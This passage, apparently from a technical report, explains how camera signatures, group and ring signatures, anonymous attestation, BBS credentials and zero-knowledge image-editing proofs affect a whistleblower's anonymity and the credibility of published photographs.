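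The maker can identify which customer has a certificate from the licence or account. This matters little to a staff photographer whose name appears under every picture. A freelance photographer in a conflict zone, however, may need to stay anonymous in public and still want the pictures to be credible. The maker's customer list is then another record that somebody could seize. The hospital employee could not have used Sony's or Canon's service in its early form.

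One of Schneier's readers distinguished two groups of customers a camera maker might have in mind. Whistleblowers want hard evidence that a picture is untouched, with nothing linking it to them, while copyright holders want evidence that a particular camera took it. A lasting key and a visible serial number suit copyright holders well.

The table compares what three observers could learn from a signed photograph that the newspaper published without altering it. The iPhone column assumes the source developed the picture first.

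| Observer | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro | Camera with a lasting key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The capture time, with no link to other pictures through the keys | A time window and the type of phone, with no public link to other pictures | Every other published picture with the same key, and often a serial number |
| The maker | Which certificates it issued, and to which connection if it broke its own policy | Which sensor took the picture, and what else that sensor took in Reference mode | Which camera has the certificate, and often which customer |
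| Someone holding the device | Any copy still stored on the phone | Any copy still stored on the phone, and the negative if it is still there | The same key, even if all the pictures are gone |

The phones do better in the last row, provided that the source has deleted the right files. A new picture from her Pixel would be signed with a different key, and a new reference image from an iPhone would have the same Apple signature as everyone else's. But Rechsteiner reports that after the iPhone develops a negative, it moves the negative to the folder of deleted photographs for 30 days, unless the owner saves it. During that time, anyone who seized and unlocked the phone could find a file in which that phone's own sensor had signed the picture.

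### Withdrawing trust from false pictures

Every signing system needs a way to deal with devices that attackers have taken over. To withdraw trust from everything such a device has signed, the issuer has to know which pictures it signed. A record that lets the issuer link pictures to an attacker's phone also lets it link pictures to a whistleblower's. Designers of group signatures, which hide one signer among many, face the same conflict between revoking compromised signers and keeping honest ones anonymous.

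In August 2026, a researcher showed that compromised Android phones could sign false images. A year earlier, Lynch and Hanna had acknowledged that the security of any credential depends on the app, the operating system, and whether the owner has installed the latest security updates.

Suppose an attacker's phone has signed 1,000 pictures, and fact-checkers have identified 20 of them as fakes. If each picture has its own certificate and the issuer has kept no log, the issuer can revoke the certificates of those 20 pictures, because it can read them in the files. It can't find the other 980 certificates, even though some of those pictures may also be fakes that nobody has noticed. The time-stamps keep the pictures valid even after their certificates expire.

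An issuer that kept a log could revoke all 1,000 certificates at once. Google says it keeps no such log, and without one it could not do this.

Lynch and Hanna do not mention revocation, but Google publishes a list of Android attestation keys that it no longer trusts, which other companies can use to reject requests from affected devices. Google could also use the check on security updates to refuse new certificates to all phones that lack a particular fix, which would not single anybody out. Both measures stop future signatures but do not identify false pictures that a phone has already signed.

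In September 2025, weeks after Nikon's authentication service opened, a photographer found that the Z6III could sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking them all meant that Nikon did not have to work out which pictures were false, but honest photographers lost their credentials too.

Apple chose to keep the record. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it can revoke individual photographs or all those from one sensor, and can refuse to authenticate new pictures from a suspect sensor. Revocations apply retroactively, so a picture that passed every check in October could fail in December.

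The company promises to do this without revealing which pictures came from the same sensor. Each viewer's device checks its own copy of the revocation list, so a reporter who examines a leaked photograph does not alert Apple, whereas checking a C2PA file online might alert an issuer. But if Apple revoked 40 photographs from one sensor and their identifiers appeared together in a single update, somebody who compared the old list with the new one could still guess that they belonged together. Mixing them with revocations from other sensors would make that guess much weaker.

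Revocation can also harm a source whose pictures are real. One of Schneier's readers worried that somebody could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone, or merely claim that it was compromised, to invalidate the evidence on it. Apple has not reported any such case. Apple might also revoke real pictures by mistake. Gregory explains that its fraud analysis allows it to revoke all of a sensor's images if a series of them drifts too far from what Apple's sensors should produce, and damage to a sensor might conceivably cause such drift. The photographer would have trouble contesting the decision because the model that scores the images is secret, and an anonymous photographer might have to come forward to try.

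## Group signatures, ring signatures and anonymous credentials

Cryptographers have published several ways to sign a file that let anyone check that the signer belongs to a group, such as a hospital's staff or the owners of genuine phones, without learning which member signed. The schemes differ mainly in who can still identify the signer. One official can do so with a group signature, but nobody can with a ring signature, even if the signer is proven to have lied. Direct anonymous attestation and Intel's version of it, EPID, can block a misused device without identifying its owner. BBS credentials let people prove selected facts about themselves without leaving a signature that anyone could track.

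### Group signatures and the opener

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. In their design, a manager sets up the group, and each member has a secret signing key. A verifier uses one public key to check any member's signature and learns only that some member signed. The manager also has a key that reveals which member signed. Later designs often give the role of identifying signers to a separate party, called the opener.

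Over the next decade, researchers added many further requirements, often without defining them exactly. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003), replaced the list with two precise definitions. They describe a scheme as four operations:

1. Key generation produces the group's public key, the opening key and a signing key for each member.
2. A member uses a signing key to sign a message.
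3. Anyone can use the public key to verify the signature.
4. The opener uses the opening key to recover the signer's identity from the signature.

"Foundations of Group Signatures" defines anonymity as a game. An attacker receives all the members' signing keys, then chooses two members and a message. One of the two, picked at random, signs the message, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker may also have any other signature opened, which reveals who signed it. A scheme has "full-anonymity" if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

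This is a demanding test because the attacker has the signer's own key. If the hospital employee had signed her clip of the chained fire exit with such a scheme, someone who later extracted the key from her phone could not use it to show that she had signed the clip.

The other definition, "full-traceability", protects the group from abuse. Members who pool their signing keys, and even steal the opening key, must still be unable to produce a valid signature that cannot be opened or that opens to a member who was not involved. Bellare and colleagues showed that the two definitions imply the older requirements. They also concluded that unlinkability and anonymity are technically the same property here, since any way of linking two signatures to the same signer would help an attacker win the guessing game.

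In their own construction, the member signs the message in the ordinary way, then encrypts that signature, a certificate and an identity number so that only the opener can read them. The member also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are correct. Every group signature therefore contains the signer's identity in encrypted form. The construction was too slow for practical use, but *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presented a scheme whose signatures are about as long as standard ones, using a variant of the same definitions.

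The opening key puts a source at risk. The hospital could open her signature itself if it ran the group. If a newspaper or trade union held the key, a court could order it to open the signature, or an intruder could steal the key. Full-anonymity gives no protection here, because its definition assumes that the attacker never has the opening key.

An opening key is in one respect more dangerous than an issuer's log. A company such as Google can promise to keep no log, but an opener can't protect signers by keeping no records, because each published file contains the signer's identity in a form the key can reveal. Anyone who obtains the key can identify the signer of every file the group has ever signed.

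Bellare and colleagues discuss giving one manager the key for admitting members and another the key for opening signatures. The hospital could then enrol its staff without being able to unmask them, although a government might be able to compel both managers. Bellare and colleagues also consider an opener who lies, either by accusing an arbitrary member or by claiming that a signature cannot be opened. They propose that the opener publish a proof with each result. The proof protects innocent staff, but when the opener names the real source, it also gives her employer evidence that she would find very hard to deny.

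Staff turnover can also help identify a signer. If a group accepts signatures only from current members, it has to change its public key when somebody leaves. Anyone who checks an old signature against successive public keys can then work out when the signer joined and left. If the employee's signature stopped verifying in June, the hospital would need to look only at the people who had just left. The group can instead keep old signatures valid, but then members have to contact the issuer regularly for new signing keys.

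### Ring signatures and the unnamed official

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman removed the manager in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). Their example is Bob, a fictional cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would prove that the story came from the cabinet but would also identify Bob. An anonymous message would hide him but give the journalist no reason to believe it. A group signature would need his colleagues' cooperation, and the prime minister might control the manager.

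With a ring signature, Bob lists all the cabinet members as possible signers and signs using his own private key and the other members' public keys. The others do not have to agree or even know about it. They only need to have public keys already, perhaps for shopping online.

For three possible signers, the ring equation is

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

E is a cipher whose key is a hash of the message, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The signer chooses v at random. Each y comes from applying one member's public key to a number x. Anyone can calculate y from x, but only the owner of the private key can calculate x from y.

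The method also works in miniature with single digits, though without any security. Replace ⊕ with addition, and let E multiply by 3 and add 4. Let every public key cube x, and keep only the last digit of each result. RSA, a common signature system, also raises x to a power, but each person has a different and enormous number in place of 10. Suppose Ben wants to sign in a ring with Ann and Carla:

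1. Ben picks v = 5 at random.
2. He picks a random x for each of the others. Ann's is 2, which gives y₁ = 8. Carla's is 7, whose cube is 343, which gives y₃ = 3.
3. He calculates forwards from v through Ann's place in the ring and backwards from v through Carla's. Only y₂ = 7 makes the two ends meet.
4. He uses his private key to find the x that produces 7. It is 3, whose cube is 27.

Ben publishes the three public keys, v = 5, and the x values 2, 3 and 7. A reader turns each x into a y and goes round the ring:

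| Member | Add y to the previous result | Multiply by 3 and add 4 | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 + 5 = 13, keep 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 + 3 = 10, keep 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 + 4 = 7 | 25 | 5 |

The last result is 5, the same as the starting value, so the signature is valid. Someone with none of the three private keys could calculate each y from an x but could not find the x needed to make the last result equal the starting value.

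Nothing in the signature shows that Ben closed the ring. Ann could have produced the same numbers by picking 3 and 7 at random for the other two and using her private key to find 2. Carla could have done the same. Rivest and colleagues prove that every valid set of numbers is equally likely whoever signs, so even an observer with unlimited computing power can't do better than a one-in-three guess. There is no opening key for a court to demand. If a judge made the journalist hand over the signed story, it would still point equally to every cabinet member. Bob still has to send it through an anonymising service, because the signature doesn't hide his network address.

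Each member of the ring adds only one or two multiplications to signing and checking, but the signature has to list everyone in the ring. With common 2,048-bit RSA keys, each person adds about 530 bytes, so a signature listing all 6,000 hospital employees would be about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. The hospital employee could use a smaller ring, but using different rings for different documents can narrow the search. If she signed one document in a ring of night staff and another in a ring of nurses, and the hospital concluded that the same person had leaked both, only the night nurses would remain as suspects.

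The same anonymity protects a cabinet member who makes the story up. The signature would give the lie the credibility of a cabinet source, and nobody could trace the liar, expel them from the ring or stop them from signing again. It would also cast suspicion on colleagues who never agreed to take part and cannot prove their innocence. A newspaper would still have to check the story, since the signature shows only that a member of the ring signed it.

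Rivest and colleagues offer an optional way for Bob to claim credit later, for instance if he succeeds in toppling the prime minister. He generates the other members' numbers from a secret seed instead of choosing them truly at random, and can later publish the seed to prove that he was the signer. With a seed, his anonymity is no longer unconditional, because an attacker with enough computing power could search for it. An investigator might also find the seed on Bob's computer.

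When a ring signature is published, readers as well as the journalist can verify that a member of the ring signed the message. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* describes a variant in which the journalist can be sure that a member of the ring sent the message but can't convince anyone else. That might suit a source who wants to give a reporter background information, but it would not help a newspaper prove to the public that a video is real.

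### Chips that prove they are genuine

Makers of secure hardware face a similar problem, since a chip has to prove that it is genuine without identifying its computer. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes why simpler solutions fail. A permanent key for each chip would link everything the chip signed. If all chips share one key, a single theft of that key makes fakes indistinguishable from real chips. An intermediary that issues each chip new certificates, much as Google does for the Pixel 10, may hold records that identify the chip.

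Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen proposed direct anonymous attestation in 2004. Camenisch calls it "a group signature scheme without the capability to open signatures". The issuer checks which chip is applying, then certifies the chip's secret key without seeing it. The chip then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it has a certified key without revealing the certificate.

Schnorr's identification protocol is a simple proof of this type. The chip has a secret number x, and everyone knows g and y = gˣ, calculated in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from y to x.

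1. The chip picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c.
3. The chip sends s = r − cx.
4. The verifier checks that t = gˢ × yᶜ.

The check works because the two terms containing x cancel. The random r hides x in the chip's answer. A chip that didn't know x could not reliably answer an unpredictable c. To sign a message, the chip replaces the verifier's c with a hash that covers the message. Direct anonymous attestation uses more elaborate proofs that do not reveal a fixed y, because a fixed y would identify the chip.

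Each of its signatures also includes a base, ζ, and a value

N = ζᶠ

where f is the chip's secret key. If the chip picks a new ζ every time, outsiders can't match the values. If it calculates ζ from the verifier's name, it gives that verifier the same N on every visit. A newsroom could use this to recognise a returning source, while a newsroom with a different ζ could not match its own records to the first one's.

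Verifiers can also use N to reject signatures made with a stolen key. If criminals extract a chip's f and publish it, verifiers can calculate ζᶠ for any signature and check whether it matches N. But the same check also exposes the chip's earlier signatures. A group signature that meets Bellare and colleagues' definition of full-anonymity doesn't have this weakness, so it would be safer for a source whose key was later stolen, provided that nobody also obtained the opening key.

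Verifiers using random bases cannot revoke a stolen key that the thief keeps private. Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, known as EPID, solved this without adding an opener. They describe three ways to revoke a member:

- If the secret key is known, verifiers reject signatures made with it.
- If only a suspicious signature is known, the revocation manager puts that signature on a list. Every member who signs later must prove, in zero knowledge, that their key did not make it.
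- The issuer can also recommend revoking a particular member, for instance after learning that a device has been compromised.

In EPID, the manager blocks the device that made a suspicious signature without knowing which device it is. Brickell and Li decided against an opener because it could trace people without their knowledge. Members can read the revocation list and check whether they are on it. The list still creates some risk for a source, because if an authority put her signature on it, anyone who later seized her phone could see that the phone could not produce the required proof.

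Such a list would only partly help against an attacker's phone that has already signed many false pictures. Adding the signature from one of them to the list would stop verifiers from accepting new pictures from that phone. It would not identify the other false pictures the phone had already signed, because a photograph signed last month can't contain a proof about a list published today. Only someone with the phone's key could recognise them all.

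Intel began building EPID keys into its products in 2008 and announced in 2016 that it had distributed more than 4.5 billion of them. In Intel's system, the issuer generates the members' keys and then destroys its own copies. A source would have to trust the issuer to have done this, because an issuer with copies could test each key against a signature to find which one made it. Intel also notes that checks become slower as a revocation list grows, and suggests moving uncompromised devices to a new group when that happens.

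Intel said in 2022 that its newer Scalable server processors did not support EPID, mainly because data centre customers had moved to conventional signatures, which gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. A data centre generally knows which machines it owns, so it has less reason than a source to want a chip that signs anonymously. Intel shut down its EPID-based service for attesting protected areas of memory on 2 April 2025.

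Anonymity also depends on the software and hardware used with the signature. Camenisch points out that the software on a computer controls what its chip sends out, so compromised software can add an identifier to each message. A phone's camera app could do the same. In *Subversion-resilient enhanced privacy ID*, Faonio, Fiore and colleagues (2020) warn that subverted hardware could hide identifying information, or even the signing key, in its signatures. Security proofs can also be wrong. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found errors in the published proofs for anonymous attestation in TPM 2.0, an international standard for security chips.

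### BBS credentials

A membership proof reveals one fact, but a reporter may want to know more about a source, such as her profession. BBS, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, began as part of their group signature scheme and now underlies digital credentials with many entries. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos et al., 2025) describes how an issuer signs all the entries with a single signature. The holder can later use selective disclosure to reveal some entries and prove that the issuer signed them, while revealing nothing about the rest.

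Suppose a professional body gives the hospital employee a credential with her name, registration number, employer and job. She could disclose her employer and keep the other details hidden. Each time she presents the credential, her software creates a new zero-knowledge proof that she has the issuer's signature, without showing the signature itself. Two such proofs look unrelated, even to the issuer, whereas the issuer of a one-use certificate can recognise the public key it certified.

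She can also tie the proof to a particular file. BBS lets the holder add a "presentation header", data that acts as a message she has signed. If the header contained a hash of her clip, nobody could attach her proof to a different video.

Unlinkability applies only to the proof, so the facts she discloses can still help someone identify her or connect her clips. If her employer has 60 radiographers and she reveals that she is one of them, the number of people she could be falls from 6,000 to 60. Two clips that disclose the same employer and job are also easier to connect than two that disclose only the same employer.

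The issuer normally sees all the values it signs, but an extension called Blind BBS lets it sign some without seeing them. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) describes another extension, which lets a verifier recognise proofs from the same holder over time. Like a ζ based on the verifier's name, this could help a newsroom tell whether two tips came from one person.

In July 2026, the research arm of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, was still working on the BBS specification. The IETF's record, *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026), lists revision 10 of the draft, dated 8 January 2026 and set to expire on 12 July, with no publication number. Its intended status is informational, so publication would not make it an internet standard.

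In March 2025, Greg Bernstein, who works on the BBS drafts, said that cryptography experts had reviewed the scheme and that the team hoped to reach the last call for comments (W3C, *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14*, 2025). Sixteen months later, in *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS*, Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues (2026) were still asking whether to request another expert review. They reported that the European Union was considering BBS-based credentials for its digital identity wallet, which would need additional modules for revocation and for binding a credential to one device. Without device binding, an employee could give a copy of her credential to somebody outside the hospital.

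A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, but Looker and colleagues explain that it could not uncover what the proofs hide. For a source, forgery is less harmful than exposure. A future attacker might cast doubt on her old clip by showing that such proofs can now be forged, but could not use the proof to find her name.

### Using the schemes for cameras and newsrooms

The table compares what the signatures themselves allow, leaving aside anything the file reveals.

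| Scheme | Who can link two files | Who can open a signature | How revocation works | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature | The opener | The opener | Depends on the design; the manager may have to replace the group's keys | Who the members are |
| Ring signature | Nobody | Nobody, unless the signer keeps a seed and reveals it | There is none | Nothing, because there is no issuer |
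| Direct anonymous attestation and EPID | A verifier, if the chip uses a base tied to its name; anyone who obtains the chip's key | Nobody | Verifiers reject exposed keys; EPID can also block the maker of a listed signature | Which chip joined, and in Intel's system its key, until Intel destroys the copy |
| BBS credential | Nobody, unless the holder uses the per-verifier extension | Nobody | Needs an additional module | Every entry it signs, except any that it signs blind |

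Current C2PA files cannot use these schemes for their main signature. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) explains that the standard supports only conventional certificates, which an issuer can always recognise. An earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, considered putting a privacy-preserving credential in an identity assertion. That alone would not make the source anonymous, because the file would still need an ordinary signature covering all its assertions, and that signature could be linked to the source.

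Paquin proposes extending the standard to support BBS, and has built a prototype that ties a BBS proof to a file's hash. In one scenario, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show that a news agency vouches for her without revealing her name. By design, the agency cannot find out which of its photographers took the picture, so no court can compel it to identify her. A BBS credential from the agency could meet these requirements, unlike a group signature that the agency can open.

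However, the agency could not tell from the signature which of its photographers had submitted a staged picture. By contrast, IPTC's clean slate stamping lets the newsroom investigate a false picture, but the newsroom may also hold a record of who supplied it. An agency that worried more about staged pictures than about court orders would reasonably prefer to know who supplied each picture.

In another of Paquin's scenarios, a whistleblower records incriminating conversations on a phone and signs the audio with a corporate identity that the employer issued but cannot trace. This signature shows that the phone's owner works for the company, whereas a camera signature shows only that the phone is genuine. The employer has to issue a credential that its staff could use against it, but it might do so for ordinary business reasons, just as Bob's colleagues had obtained their public keys.

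### What the proofs assume and leave out

The security proofs rely on mathematical problems being hard to solve. EPID, for example, depends on two assumptions about calculations with very large numbers. Many of the proofs also treat a hash function's outputs as perfectly random, which is useful but not literally true. Unusually, the anonymity of the basic ring signature does not depend on any problem being hard, though its protection against forgery does.

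These schemes do not enlarge a small group of possible signers. Bellare and colleagues' anonymity game starts with two possible signers and tests whether the signature helps the attacker choose between them. If a hospital has already narrowed its search for a source to six employees, a perfect group signature leaves all six under suspicion. It also does not disguise a voice in the recording.

An issuer can also make the group smaller than it appears. EPID signatures reveal the signing chip's group, so if an issuer divides its devices into many groups, each device can hide only among the others in its own group. A dishonest issuer could even give each person a different public key while claiming that everyone has the same one. Members and verifiers would notice only if they compared the keys they had received.

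Enrolment creates another record. Suppose only 20 of the hospital's 6,000 employees had signed up for an anonymous staff credential, and the source used hers to sign the clip of the fire exit. The hospital could start with those 20 people, even if it could not tell which of them had signed. If 4 per cent of the staff were on duty at 3:10 that morning, there would be a 46 per cent chance (0.96¹⁹) that none of the other 19 was at work, leaving her as the only candidate. If the hospital had given every employee the credential on their first day, the list would not have narrowed the search.

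## Prototypes that prove a photograph is authentic without revealing its signer or original

Blurring a face in a signed photograph breaks the camera's signature, because the signature covers every pixel. Publishing the signed original too would let readers check it, but would expose the face. Since 2016, researchers have built prototypes that use zero-knowledge proofs to avoid this problem. The newspaper's software proves that the published picture came from a signed original through a permitted edit, without showing readers the original. The newest prototypes can do this on a laptop for a picture from a professional camera. However, most of these prototypes leave the signer's key public, so they hide the original but not who signed it.

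### What the proof establishes

Suppose the hospital employee's photograph of the chained fire exit had also shown a colleague, whom she wanted to black out. Under the C2PA standard, her editing program would sign the edited version with its own key. Datta, Chen and Boneh object in *VerITAS* (2024) that readers would then have to trust the program and the security of its key, and that open-source programs typically have no way to protect such a key.

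They propose that the program prove a mathematical relation instead. It has to know a picture w and a signature σ such that

f(w) = x, and σ is a valid signature on w under the key vk

Here x is the published picture, f is the edit, and vk is the public key for checking the camera's signatures. Readers see x, f and vk, but not w or σ. In the employee's case, f would be an instruction to turn certain pixels black. A reader who checked the proof would learn that every other pixel matched a picture the camera had signed, but would learn nothing about what was under the black rectangle.

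The relation hides the original but not the signer, because vk is public. If the employee's phone had its own key, vk would identify that phone as an ordinary certificate would. A program could keep vk secret too, but it would also have to prove that a trusted authority had certified the key. Otherwise anyone could generate a key and sign a fake with it.

A camera signs a hash of the picture, so the program has to prove that it hashed the hidden original correctly, and this step accounts for most of the work. A 30-megapixel original is about 90 megabytes of data, and SHA-256, a common hash function, uses operations that take a lot of computation to express in such a proof.

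### PhotoProof and ZK-IMG

Naveh and Tromer (2016) built the first working prototype, *PhotoProof*. An administrator chooses which edits to permit, and each person who edits the picture generates a new proof that also covers the previous one. A reader needs only the last proof, which does not reveal which permitted edits people used. The prototype permitted cropping, rotating, flipping and changes to brightness and contrast, but not blurring or blacking out a face.

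It handled pictures of up to 128 by 128 pixels, about the size of an icon, and needed about five minutes per edit. Naveh and Tromer estimated that a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would take up to 100 times as long, or eight and a half hours, but these figures are now outdated.

To save work, the prototype checked the camera's signature outside the proof. Every edited copy therefore had to carry a hash of the original, which let anyone tell whether two pictures came from the same photograph. If the employee had shared one corner of the photograph with friends under her own name, and the newspaper had published another corner, the matching hashes would have connected her to the leak.

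Naveh and Tromer also described how to hide which camera had signed a picture, by checking the camera's certificate inside the proof, but they did not build this. Their plan for revoking stolen keys would have partly weakened this anonymity, because it attached a hash of the camera's public key to each picture, which would have linked all the pictures from one camera.

Six years later, *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) reached 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels). It supported more kinds of edits, including blurring and blacking out selected areas. It could also prove a series of edits while publishing only hashes of the versions in between.

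Kang and colleagues' fastest result, 7.5 seconds to prove that software had resized a picture, leaves out the hash of the original, which is needed to connect the hidden picture to the camera's signature. Proving the same edit with the hash included took five and a half minutes. They also report that their software was 112 times as fast as PhotoProof on a tiny picture. But they tested a proof about contrast alone, while each PhotoProof proof had to allow for every permitted edit, so better methods may account for only part of the difference.

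ZK-IMG can also keep the edited picture secret until the photographer publishes it. She first publishes the picture's hash and a proof, and anyone can check the picture against both once it is released. The employee could use this to show that her photograph existed in March and publish it after she had left the hospital. Hiding both the original and the edited picture took up to 37 minutes and 308 gigabytes of memory, so she would need to rent a large server.

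### VerITAS and full-size photographs

Datta and colleagues made proofs for full-size pictures possible by switching to a hash that is much easier to prove than SHA-256. It multiplies the pixel values by a fixed public table of numbers, and a second hash then shortens the result.

A picture of four pixels shows why multiplication helps. Say their values are 3, 1, 2 and 0, and the table has two rows:

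| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Row A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Row B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 × A + 3 × B | 8 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 37 |

The hash is 5 and 9. To check both numbers at once, the software multiplies the rows by random numbers, here 2 and 3, and adds them together. Combining the hash numbers the same way gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 9 = 37, and applying the combined row to the pixels also gives 37. If either number in the hash were wrong, the two totals would almost certainly differ, as long as the multipliers were unpredictable and came from a large enough range. The software therefore has to prove only one sum instead of one for each row. The real table has 128 rows and 30 million columns, and the proof keeps the pixel values hidden. The proof must also show that each value is between 0 and 255, because a forger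 who could use larger numbers might find another picture with the same hash.

Datta and colleagues tested two versions. One took 24 minutes to prove the hash of a 30-megapixel picture, but a reader needed more than three minutes to check the proof. The other took an hour to produce a proof, which a reader could check in a fifth of a second. A newspaper makes the proof once and thousands of readers may check it, so the version with faster checking would usually be the better choice.

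The table gives each team's own results for the largest pictures it tested. The ZK-IMG column covers edits that hide the original picture but not the edited one, and the VerITAS column covers the version that readers can check quickly.

| | PhotoProof, 2016 | ZK-IMG, 2022 | VerITAS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 128 × 128 pixels | 1,280 × 720 pixels | 30 to 33 megapixels |
| Edits tested | Crop, rotate, flip, transpose, brightness and contrast | Crop, resize, contrast, white balance, colour conversion, filters such as blur | Crop, resize, greyscale, blur |
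| Time to prove | 5 minutes per edit | 5 to 10 minutes | 60 minutes for the hash, plus 1 to 6 per edit |
| Memory | 2.6 GB for the proving key alone | 71 to 102 GB | 72 GB for the hash |
| Proof size | 2.7 KB | 3 to 6.5 KB | 28 KB for the hash, plus 100 to 200 KB per edit |
| Time to check | 0.5 seconds | 5 to 8 milliseconds | 0.2 seconds for the hash, plus about 2 for the edit |
| Machine | Desktop with 4 cores and 32 GB | Cloud server with 64 virtual cores and 512 GB | Virtual machine with 12 cores and 131 GB |

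These columns show progress, but the speeds can't be compared fairly. The machines differ greatly, and the times leave out preparation, which took several minutes for some edits. The VerITAS team also measured the hash and the edits separately, and blurred a picture that was already the size used on a news site. Proving that the camera's signature was valid would have added about 45 seconds.

VerITAS also requires a new kind of camera that computes the special hash before signing, because the software could not practically start from a photograph that today's cameras have already signed. On the test machine, the new hash took 4.2 seconds, compared with 1.7 for SHA-256. The longer delay would be inconvenient when photographing a moving crowd. ZK-IMG likewise assumes a camera that uses a hash designed for these proofs.

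A later paper, *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026), found a privacy problem in two of VerITAS's edits, greyscale conversion and resizing. To convert a picture to greyscale, VerITAS calculates 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue for each pixel, rounds the result, and publishes the remainder so that readers can check the sum. The paper warns that somebody could use these remainders to reconstruct the original with high fidelity. A grey value alone fits about 65,000 colours on average, but the grey value and its exact remainder together fit only about 660. VerITAS also publishes the remainders for resizing, but it keeps them secret for blurring, so a blurred face does not have this weakness.

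### Proofs on a laptop

HyperVerITAS needs much less memory than VerITAS because it represents the picture in a different mathematical form. Greiner and colleagues tested it and three other systems on the same Apple MacBook, with an M3 chip and 36 gigabytes of memory, and had each system crop away half of a picture. Because the hardware and task were the same, their results are the fairest comparison available, though they developed one of the four systems.

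| System | Time to prove, 4 megapixels | Time to prove, 33 megapixels | Memory, 33 megapixels | Time to check, 33 megapixels | Proof size, 33 megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerITAS | 4 min 28 s | Ran out of memory | – | – | – |
| HyperVerITAS | 28 s | 6 min 43 s | 27.4 GB | 63 s | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 3 min 51 s | 30 min 30 s | 3.1 GB | 4 min 57 s | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 16 min 12 s | 1 h 52 min | 9.4 GB | 0.5 s | 11 KB |

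HyperVerITAS was by far the fastest at making proofs, but a reader would have to download 363 megabytes to check one photograph, while the unedited original would be about 100 megabytes. Naveh and Tromer had required short proofs because, if size did not matter, an editor could attach the signed original. Attaching the original would expose any face the editor had hidden, so even a huge proof has some value, but few readers would download it. Another version of HyperVerITAS had proofs of about 55 kilobytes but ran out of memory on photographs above 8 megapixels.

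TilesProof-MT and VIMz need little memory because TilesProof-MT divides the picture into tiles and VIMz proves an edit in small steps. VIMz would suit a newspaper that can wait an afternoon for the proof, because its readers could then check the picture almost instantly.

HyperVerITAS so far implements only cropping and greyscale, although its method also covers blacking out an area. It does not hide the signer. The camera's signature and the hash of the original are both public, so someone who later seized the employee's phone and found the original could hash it and confirm that the published picture came from it.

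A powerful quantum computer would also break some of the cryptography these systems use. HyperVerITAS has a version designed to resist such attacks, and *Combating Fake News with Cryptography in Quantum Era* (Iavich, 2025) proposes a similar change to VerITAS.

None of these systems handles video, which is what the employee filmed. Datta and colleagues explain that an edited video is compressed again before anyone sees it, so a proof would have to cover the compression too. Even without proving the compression, proving each frame separately would be slow. A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. HyperVerITAS takes 14.2 seconds for a 2-megapixel picture, so at that speed the clip would take about seven hours, and its proofs would fill 195 gigabytes.

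### Simpler methods for narrower jobs

A newspaper that only wants to crop a picture may not need a zero-knowledge proof. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents a signature that remains valid after the picture is cropped. According to Help Net Security's *New image signature can survive cropping, stop deepfakes from hijacking trust*, the signatures go in the comments section of a JPEG file, so ordinary software displays the picture as usual. The method would work if the colleague stood at the edge of the frame, but not in front of the door. It also cannot handle resizing, which news sites do to almost every picture.

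*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a way to hide a photograph's metadata without changing its pixels. C2PA already lets people delete a signed location, but readers then learn nothing about where the photographer was. "Soft redaction" replaces the location with a proof that shows only that the photographer was within a chosen distance of a public landmark. A photographer in a war zone could prove which region a picture came from without revealing the street.

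The software first commits to the location, which means publishing a value C that fixes the location without revealing it. It then proves that some location V and random number r exist such that

C = commit(V, r), and V is within the stated distance

On an Apple M3 Max laptop, each proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check, and was 768 bytes long. Calculating distance on a curved Earth takes a lot of computation in such a proof, so the software approximates it. In 99 per cent of trials, the error was at most 36 metres across a city and 1.1 kilometres across a country.

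The formula alone does not ensure that V is the location the camera signed. Awan and Collomosse rely on the hash of the deleted entry, which remains in the signed claim, to connect the two. A verifier would have to check that connection, or a dishonest editor could commit to a different place. The prototype stores its proof as a custom assertion, which the standard permits, but existing verifiers could not check the proof. Hiding the coordinates would do little to protect the hospital employee if the photograph showed the hospital's name on the fire exit.

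*The Birthmark Standard* (2026) relies on record-keeping instead of proofs about edits. The camera sends a server a packet of about 411 bytes containing a hash of the picture and an encrypted token. The server forwards the token, without the picture's hash, to the camera's manufacturer for validation. This separation protects the photographer only if the server and the manufacturer do not combine their records. The packet can also include the hash of an earlier version of the picture, which would link a published crop to its original.

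### Paquin's four ways to hide the signer

*Privacy for C2PA signers*, by the software engineer Christian Paquin (March 2026), compares four ways to protect the privacy of the person who signs a file. It does not cover changes to the picture.

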